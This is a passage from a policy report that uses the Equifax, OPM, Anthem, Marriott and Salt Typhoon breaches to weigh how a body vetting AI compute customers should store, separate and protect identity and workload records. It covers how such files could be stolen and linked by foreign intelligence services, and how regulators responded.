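Equifax could make this calculation because, unlike OPM, it had logs of the thieves' commands. It reran their queries on a separate system to see what each had returned. US prosecutors later alleged that the thieves wiped log files every day. Both accounts can be true if the thieves wiped the logs on some machines and missed others. A vetting body would benefit from copying its query logs to a machine that an intruder in the main system cannot reach, because after a breach each AI developer would want to know whether anyone had opened its file.

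### What the thieves could do with it

The stolen data were mainly names, Social Security numbers, birth dates, addresses and driver's licence numbers, and many of the records were incomplete. The thieves also took about 209,000 people's card numbers, and documents such as utility bills that about 182,000 people had uploaded to support their disputes. They seem not to have reached Equifax's main credit databases, since the company later used those to identify the people in the incomplete records. The thieves therefore got mostly identity data and relatively little information about people's debts. The equivalent at a vetting body would be a theft of identity records that left most of the workload records safe.

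Equifax pooled records from many lenders, then stored personal data in dozens of its own databases, which the thieves could reach with one set of passwords. A vetting body might build a well-defended central store and then weaken it in the same way, as analysts save extracts to spreadsheets and engineers copy real records into a test system.

The theft also damaged one of Equifax's products, identity checks that ask people about their past, because a thief might now know the answers. Many federal agencies relied on the credit bureaus to check people applying online, and GAO (2019) noted that the breach raised concerns about those checks. The Postal Service dropped some of its questions and began mailing codes to customers' homes. The breach suggests a kind of fraud that a vetting body would find hard to spot. Someone with the stolen file of a respectable AI company, including its tax number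 and its directors' passport details, could open an account in that company's name at a provider where it was not yet a customer. When the vetting body checked the application against its own records, everything would match.

### Four Chinese officers

In February 2020 the US government unsealed a nine-count indictment against four members of the Chinese army's 54th Research Institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud* alleges that the men got in through the Struts flaw, spent several weeks learning how Equifax had organised its databases, and then compressed the stolen files, split them up and downloaded them to computers outside the US. They allegedly hid their location by routing traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries. Officials called the breach the largest recorded theft of sensitive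 personal information by state-sponsored hackers, according to Krebs on Security (2020).

The charges are more specific than anything US officials made public about OPM. But they are still allegations, as the department points out, and no trial appears to have followed, so no court has tested how investigators linked 34 servers to four named men. A trial is probably unlikely unless one of the officers travels to a country that has an extradition treaty with the US, which China does not. The Chinese-leased address that Equifax noticed in July proves very little by itself, because the traffic passed through so many countries.

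If the allegations are true, a military unit stole personal data from one of America's largest stores of it through a publicly known flaw. As GAO explains, attackers tend to save custom-built tools for targets whose defences justify them, and ordinary tools are usually enough. A vetting body should therefore not rule out a foreign service just because a break-in was crude.

The economic espionage charges concern trade secrets, which the department identifies as Equifax's data compilations and database designs. Under those charges, Equifax was the main victim.

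### The people in the files were not the customers

Bank customers can move their money if their bank is careless with it, but the people in Equifax's files could not move their records, because they had not put them there. Equifax earned its money from lenders and other buyers, who mainly needed the records to be accurate and complete, which they still were after someone copied them. Spending on security therefore protected people who mostly paid Equifax nothing, while the company kept the savings from neglecting it. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal.

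The incentive does not explain everything, since Equifax had bought a device to inspect its traffic and had circulated the warning about Struts. But it failed to keep a mailing list and a certificate up to date, which would have cost almost nothing, and companies neglect such small jobs when nobody who matters to them will complain. The House committee, whose Republican staff wrote its report, called the breach "entirely preventable" and blamed unclear lines of authority and complicated old systems left behind by rapid growth. *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*, a Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations report issued under the names of its Republican chairman and senior Democrat, also faults the company. "Entirely" is a little strong, since a determined state could have looked for another way into those old systems. Still, the case is clearer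 than OPM's, because a patch for the flaw the attackers used had been available for two months.

Equifax's paying customers reacted late and mostly on their own behalf. The IRS and the Social Security Administration had contracts that required Equifax to report a breach only if it involved the systems that served them. This breach did not, so both agencies learned of it with the public on 7 September, 40 days after Equifax discovered it. Both then rewrote their contracts, and the IRS demanded notice of future breaches within an hour instead of a day. Regulators who relied on a vetting body would want to hear about a break-in anywhere on its network, since the Equifax thieves entered through a complaints portal and reached 48 unrelated databases.

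The IRS's experience also showed how hard it can be to leave a custodian. Before anyone had discovered the breach, the IRS had chosen Experian to take over its identity checks because Experian was cheaper. Equifax protested, which delayed the switch. On 29 September, three weeks after the breach became public, the IRS gave Equifax a short, no-bid contract worth $7.25 million, saying the service "cannot lapse". It suspended the contract after finishing its own security review, and in October GAO rejected the protest and Experian took over. The IRS could at least change supplier, but if there were only one vetting body, a regulator unhappy with that body's security would have to accept it or stop vetting customers.

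No regulator was well placed to make up for the weak incentives. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced the rule that requires financial companies to protect customer data, but it could not routinely examine credit bureaus and typically had to wait for an incident. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could examine the large bureaus and had a general power to act against unfair practices, which might have covered poor security. But it had no authority over the data protection rule, and its recent examinations had concentrated on the accuracy of reports and the handling of disputes.

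People who wanted to protect themselves could ask each bureau to freeze their file, which stops most new lenders from seeing it. Until September 2018, a freeze often cost $5 to $10 at each bureau, or $15 to $30 for all three. Senator Elizabeth Warren told CBS News that the bureaus were profiting from "a business model that rewards their failure to protect personal information". This somewhat overstates Equifax's situation after the breach, since it gave everyone a year of free monitoring and later had to pay a large settlement. Before the breach, however, the model did little to reward protecting personal information.

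### The settlement and what it changed

Punishment came slowly. When Warren made that remark, a year after the announcement, no federal agency had announced any enforcement action. In July 2019 Equifax reached a settlement with the FTC, the CFPB and 50 states and territories. It agreed to pay at least $575 million, including $300 million for a fund to help the people affected, and to add up to $125 million if the fund ran out. For 148 million people, the minimum comes to

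$575 million ÷ 148 million = about $3.90 each.

The effect of that penalty on the behaviour of a company like Equifax depends on how likely the company thinks a breach is. If it expected one every twenty years, a penalty of this size would justify spending less than $30 million a year to avoid it, or about 20 cents per person. Lost business and embarrassment would add to the penalty, but the total would match the harm to the people in the files only by coincidence.

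In the related settlement with consumers, Equifax also promised to spend at least $1 billion on security and related technology over five years, which suggests that it had been spending too little. That averages at least $200 million a year, nearly thirty times what OPM spent on security in the year its files were stolen, though the two are not really comparable because Equifax is a much larger operation.

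Outsiders can't easily judge how much safer the billion dollars made Equifax. GAO described the company's repairs in 2018 but did not test them. Officials from the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Postal Service inspected its data centres after the breach and found only minor new problems, which they told Equifax to fix. Their findings are mildly reassuring, but the inspections took place too early to show what the billion dollars achieved. The settlement also requires an outside firm to assess Equifax's security every two years. Regulators receive the results, but Equifax does not have to publish them, so the people in its files have to rely on regulators to review them carefully.

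A vetting body's incentives would depend on who paid for it. Providers would want quick, cheap checks, while regulators would want correct conclusions. But a theft of the files would do the most harm to the AI developers, and perhaps to the country that hosts them, rather than to either funder. Large developers could push back in ways that ordinary borrowers could not, for instance by demanding the right to inspect the body's systems, as Equifax's federal customers did. Small developers would probably have to accept whatever terms they were given.

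Making the body pay for any harm is the standard remedy for an externality, but it would work badly against espionage because a developer might never be able to prove in court that a rival had gained from its stolen workload record. Fixed penalties for poor security, owed whether or not anyone can prove a loss, would work better. So would preventive inspections by an agency with both access to the body's systems and the power to enforce its findings.

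### The lenders still had their files

Lenders that report borrowers to Equifax still have to keep their own records to collect the debts. Equifax's store was therefore an additional copy, which added a place to steal the information from without removing any of the old ones. The other two large bureaus, which gather much of the same data, each added another. Each bureau also combined records from many lenders, so a single theft could expose the data of over a hundred million people. A vetting body's store would likewise be an additional copy that combined records from many sources.

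If providers keep the original records safe, a vetting body does not need to keep every detail for years in case it wants to look again. It could record its conclusion, delete most of what it had collected, and go back to the provider if a question came up. Equifax had little commercial reason to do this because it sells the records. This approach would be slower, and it would not help with customers whose accounts the body has to add up across several providers. But after checking a small developer with one account and an ordinary bill, the body would have little reason to keep the directors' home addresses.

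## Anthem, Marriott and the matching of stolen files

According to US officials, Chinese hackers stole personal records from four large American collections in the 2010s: those of OPM, Equifax, the health insurer Anthem, and Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott bought in 2016. A hotel booking reveals much less than a security-clearance file, but it can be useful to a spy who has both and links them.

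### An insurer and a hotel group

The Anthem breach began on 18 February 2014, when someone at a subsidiary opened a phishing email. Anthem noticed it on 27 January 2015, according to a release from California's insurance regulator carried by YubaNet. The breach therefore went undetected for 343 days, coincidentally the same length of time as OPM's second intruder.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Member of Sophisticated China-Based Hacking Group Indicted for Series of Computer Intrusions* alleges that the thieves explored Anthem's data warehouse in October and November 2014, then sent encrypted files from it to China in January 2015. They took names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, addresses, employment details and incomes for about 78.8 million people. According to Help Net Security's *Anthem will pay $16 million to settle HIPAA violation*, Anthem later agreed to settle with the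 US health regulator for $16 million, or about 20 cents per person.

In May 2019 prosecutors charged a Chinese national, Fujie Wang, and an unidentified man with hacking and fraud offences, but their announcement did not say that either worked for a government. An earlier inquiry led by seven state insurance commissioners identified the attacker with high confidence and concluded with medium confidence that he was acting for a foreign government, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Foreign entity likely responsible for Anthem's data breach impacting 78.8M consumers*. A statement quoted by Fortune (2017) expresses "a significant degree of confidence" in the second conclusion. The more cautious version is probably the better one to use, because it separates the attacker's identity from the question of whom he worked for.

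At Starwood, intruders put malware on a web server in July 2014 and stole administrators' passwords. Marriott reviewed Starwood's security for ten months before completing its purchase of the company, but did not find the intruders until nearly two years afterwards. Its systems detected an attempt to export guest data on 7 September 2018, 1,502 days after the break-in. The intruders exported more data three days later. The Federal Trade Commission's *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc* counts 339 million guest records, including more than 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers. The records also contained flight information, the dates and places of hotel stays, and the number of children accompanying guests.

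Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over the Starwood breach. *Marriott Data Breach Is Traced to Chinese Hackers as U.S. Readies Crackdown* (Sanger, Perlroth and colleagues, 2018) cited two people briefed on the investigation who suspected hackers working for the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency. The *Washington Post*'s sources called the signs preliminary, according to GBH (2018). When Britain's data regulator fined Marriott in 2020, its release, carried by WiredGov as *ICO fines Marriott International Inc £18.4million*, still referred to an "unknown attacker".

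### One engineer in three files

An invented example shows how linkage works. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has stolen three files that mention Ruth Keller, an American engineer who designs radar and has a sister living in Chengdu.

| File | What it contains about her | What the service learns by adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Her employer and her relatives | She works on secrets and has family within China's reach |
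| Credit | $60,000 of card debt and two missed mortgage payments | She may need money |
| Hotel | Her passport number and a stay in Chengdu every October | When and where to approach her, and which passport to look out for at the border |

Each file alone would leave the service with far too many people to study. Suppose the clearance file lists 20,000 people who work on weapons and have a relative in China, that one in 20 of them is in serious debt, and that one in 50 stays at one of the chain's hotels in China in a given year. The number who meet all three conditions is

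20,000 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 20 people,

and a recruiter can study 20 people by hand. The true overlap would probably be somewhat larger, since people with relatives in China travel there more than others do.

Matching the files would not be hard. The OPM, Anthem and Equifax records all included Social Security numbers, which can link records for the same person. The Federal Trade Commission's list of the data stolen from Starwood does not include Social Security numbers, but it does include names, birth dates and addresses. Even if 30,000 Americans were called Ruth Keller, their birth dates would be spread over some 22,000 days in 60 years, so only one or two would share a given birth date, and their addresses would tell them apart.

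The real thefts gave a spy a less complete picture. The Equifax thieves seem to have missed the main credit databases, so to learn about debts the spy would have to rely on what applicants had told OPM, and perhaps on the incomes in Anthem's records.

Blackmail would also be less useful to him than it might seem. In *The OPM Hack*, a sceptical article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Robert Knake knew of only one case since the Second World War in which blackmail had got secrets out of a US government employee. Knake points out that someone who admitted past drug use on the clearance form and still got the clearance has nothing to fear from exposure. Money has worked better. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, two of the most damaging spies inside US intelligence, both spied for money, so Keller's debts would be more useful for deciding whether to make her an offer than for threatening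 her.

### Missing from the files

Stolen files can also expose people who are not in them, such as CIA officers posing as diplomats. China could have compared the staff of the US embassy in Beijing with the State Department background checks stolen from OPM, according to HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* report. If 200 Americans worked there and 185 had files, the other 15 would be worth following. Staff of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency were also at risk, according to CNN (2015).

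The method would make mistakes. A genuine diplomat could also be missing, because the State Department may do some of its own investigations. But following 15 people, several of them innocent, is much easier than following 200.

Knake thought the CIA should have anticipated this, since strangers on Twitter had worked it out within a week. He also noted that the method cannot expose officers who pose as something other than government employees. Both points are fair, but the CIA had to rely on another agency's records looking right, and even a small inconsistency can be enough to expose an officer. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reports that US officials concluded Russia had identified CIA officers in Moscow, probably because their pay differed from that of real diplomats. Some of the officials suspected China had helped by passing on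 OPM data.

### Did anyone use the files this way?

Nobody seriously disputes that intruders copied the files. China was probably behind all four thefts, but this is less certain. The US attorney general, William Barr, publicly blamed China for all four when he announced the Equifax charges in February 2020 (*Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*). He added that the US does not normally charge foreign soldiers and spies for gathering intelligence, so the lack of charges over OPM is only weak evidence against China's involvement. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told senators in 2015 that the OPM theft was a kind of espionage that the US also practises.

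China denies responsibility for the breaches. DW's *CIA withdraws officers from Beijing* (2015) reports that it has consistently rejected the accusations over OPM. After the Anthem breach, a foreign ministry spokesman called the identification of the attacker "careless", according to Scientific American's *Massive Data Breach at Health Insurer Probed by U.S. States*. After the Starwood breach, the ministry said China would investigate if anyone offered evidence, according to Fox Business' *Marriott data breach traced to Chinese hackers*. The denials carry little weight, since a guilty government would also deny responsibility. But the request for evidence is reasonable, because most of what US officials know about OPM and Starwood is still secret.

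There is much less public evidence that anyone matched the files. Barr said only that the thefts "can feed" the creation of packages for targeting people. According to Brewminate, the FBI's deputy director said when the charges came out that there was no sign so far that anyone had used the stolen Equifax data.

William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, made the firmest statement on the record. He said in the Washington Examiner's *Russia, China 'aggressively' identifying U.S. operatives* (2015) that foreign services had "absolutely" already used stolen data against American operatives. He was in a position to know, but the details were classified, and part of his job was to make government staff more careful.

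*China and Russia are Using Hacked Data to Target US Spies* (Bennett and Hennigan, 2015) reported that both countries were cross-indexing clearance forms, airline records and medical insurance forms. Official sources told the reporters that this had compromised at least one network of American engineers and scientists who help US agents abroad. When PBS News Hour asked Bennett what "compromised" meant, he said officials had evidence that China was using the information, but "we don't know exactly how". The word may mean that the network was harmed or only that its members' names were in the files.

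In the most detailed account, published by Foreign Policy, three former officials said that from about 2013 Chinese operatives quickly identified undercover CIA officers arriving in Africa and Europe, in some cases as soon as they had cleared passport control. The CIA had no conclusive proof but thought the Chinese had probably combined stolen travel, health and personnel data.

The dates do not fit the OPM theft very well. The second intruder began copying the background files in July 2014, so that copying could not have caused anything that happened in 2013. A former official told Foreign Policy that US intelligence knew of an OPM intrusion in 2012, and OPM logged so little that an earlier theft is possible. Travel data seems a better explanation. Former CIA officials said that China had databases of flights and passengers by about 2010, and that it had also stolen biometric data from Bangkok's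 international airport. A traitor inside the CIA or a flaw in its communications could also have caused the same pattern. Foreign Policy reports that such a communications flaw helped China destroy the CIA's network of agents there between 2010 and 2012.

People often cite stolen data's absence from criminal markets as evidence of espionage. Bennett said the Anthem files never came up for sale, and in *Chinese Nationals Indicted in Massive Anthem Hack* (Commins, 2019), Anthem said nobody had linked any fraud to the breach. Threatpost reported that Equifax's data had not surfaced 17 months after the company announced the theft. Ordinary thieves try to profit sooner. A different group stole Marriott guest records between 2018 and 2020, and the company found that they were mainly looking for loyalty points to spend.

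How much this absence proves depends on how criminals behave. Suppose a state and a criminal gang were equally likely to have robbed Equifax, and that stolen data surfaces within 17 months in 80% of criminal cases and 10% of state ones. If nothing surfaces, the probability that a state did it rises from 50% to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%.

But some investigators thought criminals might consider the data "too hot" to sell, according to WTSP. If gangs left half of such hauls unsold, the probability that a government has the files would be only 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%. In either case, the absence of sales helps identify who has the files but doesn't show that they have been used. Finding a few records for sale would not clear a government either, because rogue operatives sometimes use such data for crime, as a risk consultant explains in KSL's *Officials*.

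The best-documented effects are the precautions Americans took. The CIA withdrew officers from Beijing, according to unnamed officials. Douglas Wise, a former deputy director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Foreign Policy that US agencies changed how they screened applicants, in case China used the files to design more convincing applicants of its own. A theft from a vetting body could also do harm before anyone exploited it, because AI developers would have to assume that a rival government knew their plans and their key staff.

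### Separate custodians buy time

If one government was behind all four thefts, it collected clearance, insurance, credit and hotel records from custodians that stored their data separately. The thefts spanned about four years, from the first background files in July 2014 to the last hotel records in September 2018. Sanger and colleagues reported that the Trump administration planned to declassify reports of a Chinese effort, under way since at least 2014, to build a database of American executives and officials with clearances.

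A government can also buy much of what it needs. *Data-Broke*, a 2025 essay in American Affairs, describes companies that sell Americans' personal and location data, some with almost no checks on the buyer. The US restricted such sales to China and other rivals in 2024, but a front company can still buy small batches from several sellers, much as an AI developer could split a training run among providers.

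Keeping records apart still helps. The thief has to break in several times, may get caught, and may never obtain the file that would have made the others useful. Separation also slows the thief down, which matters more for some records than for others. Clapper called the OPM files "a gift that's going to keep on giving for years", but news that a developer has started a very large training run is most valuable before the model comes out. If a spy needed four years to assemble the workload records of several providers, most of the information would be out of date.

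### Matching AI developers

No public case shows anyone matching stolen workload records with other data, but the fields in those records suggest how it might work. Suppose a vetting body tries to protect its 40 largest customers by replacing their names with numbers. A thief reads that Customer 17 has been using 60,000 chips at a site in Ohio since March. Each independent yes-or-no fact that he can add halves the list, on average, and since

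2^6 = 64,

six such facts are enough to single out one customer in 40. Finding one American in 330 million would take 29. Even that is often feasible, since American Affairs cites a 2019 estimate that 15 demographic attributes would identify 99.98% of Americans. Removing the names would therefore protect a short list of AI developers very little.

An analyst could identify a customer listed only as Customer 17 by matching stolen files with other records. Chip sellers' shipping records, which might also be stolen, would show which data centre received a large batch of new chips, and when. Company registers would link an unfamiliar customer to its directors and often to its parent. On professional networking sites, engineers announce that they have joined a developer to run its training clusters, and sometimes where. A later product launch might confirm the match if the files showed a large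 run that ended a few months earlier. Once the analyst had identified Customer 17, he could follow everything else filed under that number. To limit this, the body could at least give each project a new number and keep the key on a separate system.

The identity records could be matched with the older thefts too. An AI company's head of security who once held a Navy clearance is probably in the OPM files, along with her relatives. A passport number from a KYC check could lead to an old Starwood booking. That link is weakening because Americans get a new passport number when they renew. A vetting body could weaken it further by checking the passport and recording only that it had done so, although a name and birth date would usually be enough to match the records.

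A spy could also learn from gaps in the file. A company with 50 training engineers listed on a networking site but no entry at the vetting body might own all its chips, or it might be exempt because it works for an intelligence agency. The government could hide the exemption by giving the company a false but ordinary-looking entry. Someone would then have to record which entries were false, and a spy would want that record more than any other.

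## The Salt Typhoon intrusions: similar records held by many telephone companies

American telephone companies each keep their own customers' call records, much as compute providers each keep files on theirs. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that Chinese state-backed hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, nevertheless got into at least nine American phone and internet companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The campaign, which came to light in 2024, is probably the best available test of whether records spread across many companies are safer than pooled ones.

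The hackers stole a large number of call records and the audio of some calls, according to Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. A call record shows who called whom and when, but not what they said. Similarly, a workload record leaves out the customer's code. The hackers' targets included Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, and his running mate, J.D. Vance.

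### A list of people under surveillance

The hackers also broke into several companies' lawful-intercept systems, which phone companies use to carry out wiretaps for the government. In the early 1990s Congress worried that new telephone technology would make wiretaps impossible, so in 1994 it passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The law requires every carrier to design its network so that it can copy one customer's communications, identify the numbers at the other end, and deliver both to the government. The carrier must do this unobtrusively and without exposing other people's calls. Internet-access companies and many internet phone services have had the same duty since 2005, according to *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), an order from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator.

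A tap begins when an agency brings the carrier a court order or other lawful authorisation. One of the carrier's employees must then help switch the tap on, and the network starts sending copies of the target's calls to the agency. The system stores the government's requests because they specify whose calls to copy. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) reports that some of these requests concern suspected spies.

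A foreign intelligence service that knew which of its agents were on that list could bring them home, or leave them talking on the tapped line to feed the FBI false information. It might also work out what had exposed them by comparing them with the agents who were not on the list. There is no public evidence that China has saved an agent this way, but a service that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret.

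If an intelligence service rents chips through front companies, a list of AI computing customers under suspicion would likewise show it which fronts had attracted attention. Less would be at stake for each name, since an exposed front may lose only its account, while a spy may go to prison. But a front is easier to replace, so the service could act on the list more freely.

Keeping a separate list of wiretap targets at each phone company gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose a foreign service has 12 agents in the US, four with each of three carriers, and can read only one carrier's list. It can check whether the four agents with that carrier are being tapped, and it could then tell the other eight to switch to the same carrier. If the FBI was tapping their phones, it would have to ask the new carrier for taps, and their names would appear on the list the service can read.

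The same trick would work less well with front companies. A front that moved to a compromised compute provider would learn only what that provider thought of it, unless a regulator had passed on another provider's doubts. A vetting body would hold every provider's doubts, so a thief who stole its records could check all his fronts at once without moving any of them. For this kind of record, dispersal would protect AI computing customers' files better than it protected wiretap lists.

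The intercept systems were useful to the hackers as tools as well as lists. The hackers used them to target the communications of senior politicians, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). A vetting body that could automatically fetch any customer's file from a provider would create a similar tool for hackers, so keeping few records of its own would offer little protection. Providers could have an employee approve each request, but CALEA already requires something like this for wiretaps, and it did not keep the hackers out. The employee would have to approve requests on a machine that nobody could reach from the vetting body's network.

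### Old flaws and trusted neighbours

The hackers got in mainly through publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory that agencies from twelve other countries also signed. Investigators had not seen them use a zero-day, a flaw that nobody has yet disclosed or fixed. The advisory lists five flaws for defenders to fix first. Three are in software for Cisco's routers, the machines that direct traffic through a network, and the other two are in security products from Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks.

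The oldest of the five flaws dates from 2018. Many phone companies never installed available patches for such flaws, according to Defense One. Some had years to do so, while Equifax had about two months to install the patch that would have prevented its breach.

Once inside, the hackers changed the settings on routers so that they could return, and created hidden connections that blended in with normal traffic. Some of their methods made their activity appear in a router's logs as coming from inside the network. They also moved from one company to another through trusted links, which phone companies need so that their customers can call other companies' customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory adds that the hackers might break into a device belonging to a company that did not interest them to reach a company that did. Weak security at one carrier could therefore put others at risk, even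 if their own security was good.

A House of Representatives inquiry found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies had kept equipment, data-centre space or network links in the US despite federal crackdowns, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The inquiry also found that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This does not show that the company helped the hackers, since internet traffic crosses many networks.

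The carriers were separate companies, but many ran similar machines with the same unpatched flaws. In this common failure, one flaw, credential or supplier exposes many custodians at once. Mergers probably made it worse. CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026) describes an industry full of basic weaknesses, with networks that carriers had pieced together as they bought each other. Marriott similarly inherited its intruders when it bought Starwood.

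Compute providers have less need to trust each other than phone companies do. Verizon's exchanges have to connect to AT&T's, but Amazon's customer files don't need to be reachable from Google's network. But a vetting body would create links between itself and every provider, which is another reason to let providers submit records to it but not read any.

### How many companies and people

| | Latest figure | Date of report |
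|---|---|---|
| US phone and internet companies the hackers got into | At least 9 | November 2026 |
| US companies they targeted | More than 200 | August 2025 |
| Organisations the FBI warned | At least 600 | August 2025 |
| Countries affected | More than 80 | February 2026 |
| Americans whose information they stole | Well over 1 million | February 2026 |

Most of these figures come from the FBI. Michael Machtinger, a senior FBI cyber official, gave the most recent ones in February 2026, when he told a conference that the hackers had taken information directly from well over a million Americans. SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) gives the figure of 200 companies. That figure and the 600 warnings both include organisations outside the phone industry, and a warning meant only that the hackers had shown an interest, so neither figure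 counts successful thefts.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the hackers are completely gone. In December 2024 US officials said they were still inside the companies' networks, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). By May 2025 the industry said it had removed them, but people who knew about the investigations were not convinced, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025). In February 2026 Machtinger said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing".

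Confirming that the intruders are gone is harder when many companies hold the records. According to the official timeline of the OPM breach, the intruders were out nine days after they were discovered. Even if that was optimistic, OPM was a single agency that could examine all of its own systems and give an answer. Each phone company can report only on its own systems, and one that still has intruders may give them a way back into others. Companies can also refuse to share what they know. Senator Maria Cantwell said in February 2026 that AT&T and Verizon were preventing the release of documents about the intrusions.

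### What dispersal achieved

Officials say the hackers targeted nine American carriers. The country has far more than nine, so some probably escaped, but the nine include Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, the three companies that run national mobile networks. If a hundred small carriers escaped, that protected relatively few people. Computing for AI is concentrated too. If the four largest of 40 compute providers hosted 90% of the biggest training runs, a thief could reach data on 90% of those runs by breaking into only those four.

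The theft seems to have been partial. Two million victims would be about 0.6% of the US population, whereas the Equifax breach affected 148 million Americans. This is the strongest evidence in this case for dispersal, but there are other possible explanations. The hackers may have wanted only certain people's records, although the FBI has called their targeting indiscriminate. They may also have taken more than anyone knows, since some of their methods disguised their activity in the logs.

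The number of victims also understates what a spy could learn. If each of a million people regularly calls 20 others, their records could contain up to 20 million more phone numbers. The hackers did not need everyone's records to reach the phones of a presidential candidate and his running mate. A spy interested in AI would likewise care about a few dozen developers, and a theft that covered only 1% of customers could still include all of them.

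The intrusions may have taken longer to discover because the records were spread across many companies. US officials began investigating in late spring 2024, according to Axios, and had not established the full extent of the intrusions by that December. The FBI dates the intrusions from at least 2019, which implies a delay of about five years. The joint advisory says the hackers had been active since at least 2021, which implies a delay of about three. Both dates are for the whole campaign, so the hackers may have spent less time inside any one American carrier.

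Public accounts are clearer about when the investigation began and how the search spread than about what first exposed the hackers. According to trade groups that the FCC cites, some carriers passed signs of the intrusion to federal agencies, which then helped other carriers remove the hackers. This suggests why a carrier working alone might miss an intruder. An engineer at one company who sees that a router has started admitting an unfamiliar address may take it for a colleague's mistake, while someone who saw the same address at three companies would suspect a campaign.

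In principle, having many custodians also provides more chances to catch an intruder. If nine carriers each had a 10% chance of noticing the hackers in a given year, independently of each other, the chance that at least one would notice is

1 − 0.9^9 = 61%.

The carriers had similar blind spots, so their chances of detecting the intruders were not independent. In December 2024, federal agencies issued guidance telling carriers to log network activity, list all their devices and change default passwords. If the industry needed this advice, it was probably not watching its routers closely. Intruders stayed in Starwood's systems for more than four years, so poor monitoring can explain a long delay in detection even when one company holds the records.

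Machtinger said the companies that worked with the government early were the most successful at limiting the damage. Those companies may have been better run, but it is plausible that warnings helped. The carriers could also exchange warnings without pooling their customers' records, because an address that an intruder has used does not reveal who a carrier's customers are. Compute providers could likewise share a centre for detecting attacks while keeping their customer files separate.

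### Rules or cooperation

The FCC tried to make carriers improve their security in January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It ruled that CALEA already required them to protect their networks against all unauthorised interception. It said a carrier was unlikely to comply without basic precautions such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and using two-factor authentication, and that failing to patch known flaws would also appear to break the law. The FCC also proposed rules that would have made a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters, write and follow plans for managing security risks.

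Ten months later, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC voted 2–1 to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The majority argued that CALEA covers only interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", where it connects calls, and not its whole network. It also argued that the law protects communications in transit but not stored data, and that the FCC could not enforce the law directly without first adopting rules.

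The majority also thought the ruling would not work, because it applied to every carrier regardless of size and did not specify which flaws to fix first. They considered cooperation more flexible and said it had already led carriers to patch faster, review who had access to their systems and share more information. The industry agreed, and USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), from three trade groups, said companies needed the flexibility to respond quickly to complex threats.

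Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, dissented. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez (2025) argued that voluntary agreements cannot make the weakest company improve, and that the intrusions would not have happened if cooperation were enough. She also pointed out that carriers already faced some security requirements under other laws, so the FCC evidently accepted that rules were sometimes necessary. If the January ruling was vague and rushed, she argued, the FCC should consult the public and write a better one, which she had proposed and her colleagues had declined to do.

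The majority has the stronger argument on procedure, and its reading of "switching premises" is at least plausible. Its claim that the ruling did not address the threat is much weaker. The hackers relied on known flaws that carriers had not patched, and the ruling required carriers to patch such flaws. The improvements the majority praised were quite similar to those in the ruling. The main difference was that a carrier could stop making them without breaking a rule, and the evidence that carriers had made them came largely from the carriers' own trade groups.

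The majority's point about stored data applies to AI computing customers' identity and workload records. These records are stored, so a law that protected only communications in transit would not cover them. Making compute providers protect them would take a law that explicitly required it.

The legal status of the reversal is in dispute. GAO's *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (July 2026) concluded that the FCC should have submitted its decision to Congress, which can use a special procedure to overturn new rules. The FCC had not done so because it regarded the decision as a ruling on a particular case rather than a rule. GAO disagreed because the decision affected all carriers and set future policy. GAO did not decide which side had read CALEA correctly.

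In June 2022, before the intrusions became public, a report commissioned by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) concluded that American phone networks had "major structural vulnerabilities". CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that if CISA had published it at once, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent the intrusions.

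This seems optimistic. The FBI says the campaign had been under way since 2019, so a law passed after June 2022 might have shortened it but could not have prevented all of it. Congress has not imposed standards even since the intrusions became public. One weakness the report identified was SS7, an old system that phone networks use to exchange information about calls, but former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used it for some early reconnaissance, not to break into American networks. The report was more accurate in warning that international connections between networks could give attackers "trusted" access.

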